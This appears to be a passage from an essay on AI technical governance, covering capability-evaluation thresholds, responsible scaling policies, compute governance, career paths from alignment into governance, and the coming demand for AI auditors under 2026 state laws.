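Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can complete ten out of twenty tasks. A new model completes seven, so the developer releases it. A month later, users find a better way to instruct it, and it completes eleven. The test accurately measured what the model did that day, but the rule left no room for improvement. A more careful rule might require extra safeguards at five tasks and specify how long testers must spend trying to raise the score. The lower threshold will also apply to some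 harmless models, and companies will complain about the delay. Officials, as much as engineers, should decide how much delay to accept.

In September 2023 ARC Evals, which also worked on the tests, proposed the responsible scaling policy, in which a company states which capabilities would be too dangerous under its present safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first such policy that month. At this stage the company wrote the rule, ran many of the tests and decided what the results meant, and outside testers could examine a model only with its permission. A legislature can change this by requiring the tests or by giving outsiders the right to run them.

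Shavit gave an example of a rule that would need both compute governance and evaluations. If a developer used more than a certain amount of computation to train a model to write code by trial and error, the model would not be allowed to score above a set level on chosen tests. Inspectors would need the chip check to establish how the developer trained the model, and evaluators would establish what it could do. The chip check would also help show that the evaluators had received the model produced by that training run. Shavit warned that researchers couldn't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the amount of training, so choosing the numbers in such a rule would take research.

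Alignment students already had most of the skills needed to be evaluators but few of those needed to check chips. This may be why testing organisations could grow quickly in 2023 while only a handful of people worked on hardware.

### People who changed fields

Several people who now work on technical governance started in alignment. Peter Barnett, a MATS alumnus who helped build MIRI's technical governance team, had previously worked on alignment theory at MIRI. He and Lisa Thiergart moved to governance as the institute was changing direction, so they did not need to find a new employer. Friedman, Baker's fellow mentor, studied computer science at Vanderbilt and worked at Redwood Research, best known for research on controlling AI systems, before going to RAND to work on AI security and verification.

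Others took less direct routes. Aidan O'Gara, a mentor in technical governance at MATS, began as a data scientist at a financial technology company, according to his MATS profile. He later researched policy and machine learning at three AI safety organisations, including Epoch and GovAI. He is now studying for a doctorate in AI at Oxford and helps a foundation decide which AI safety projects to fund.

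Fewer of the examples are of people who moved the other way, from the social sciences into technical institutions. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a Stanford political scientist recalls teaching a class on ethics, policy and technological change with a fellow political scientist and the university's most popular computer science lecturer. The class led to a book and to online teaching for people in the technology industry. He grew more interested in AI safety and eventually spent a year at the American AI Safety Institute. He learned about the technology from a colleague he taught with, which is close to Bernardi's advice that governance people make friends with engineers.

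None of these people seems to have needed a course that combined the two subjects. They had strong degrees, and most had worked for well-connected organisations or had mentors who knew the field. A student at a university without such contacts might have needed a course much more, and these histories are most likely to leave out students like her.

### Who will do the audits

The first large organisations in this area hired people because a company, a foundation or a government wanted to know what models could do. Laws from 2026 add more regular demand. Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California will have a registry of auditors. The software engineer who criticised the 2022 essay for ignoring who would use its tools had also predicted huge demand for companies with practical experience of auditing AI, and called this a big opportunity.

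"Huge" may turn out to be an exaggeration for audits of this kind, because there are few large developers and a few specialist firms could probably cover them. But each firm would need people who can judge whether a test was good enough, check the evidence behind a company's claims, and relate both to the wording of a law. Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would be auditing, or might like to. A legislature that wants independent auditors therefore needs more qualified people than the number of audits suggests.

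The evidence that such people were already scarce comes from Reuel and colleagues in 2024, the hiring managers and the Berkeley workshop, and it is mostly testimony from people who would like more applicants. A count of jobs left unfilled for six months would be much better evidence, especially if it separated jobs that nobody was qualified for from jobs that paid too little.

Universities and fellowships have some time to prepare for the audits. An engineer could take BlueDot's technical and governance courses this winter and apply in 2027 for an auditing fellowship, which both MATS and ERA now offer. If accepted, she would finish at about the time the first firms were hiring for the Illinois audits.
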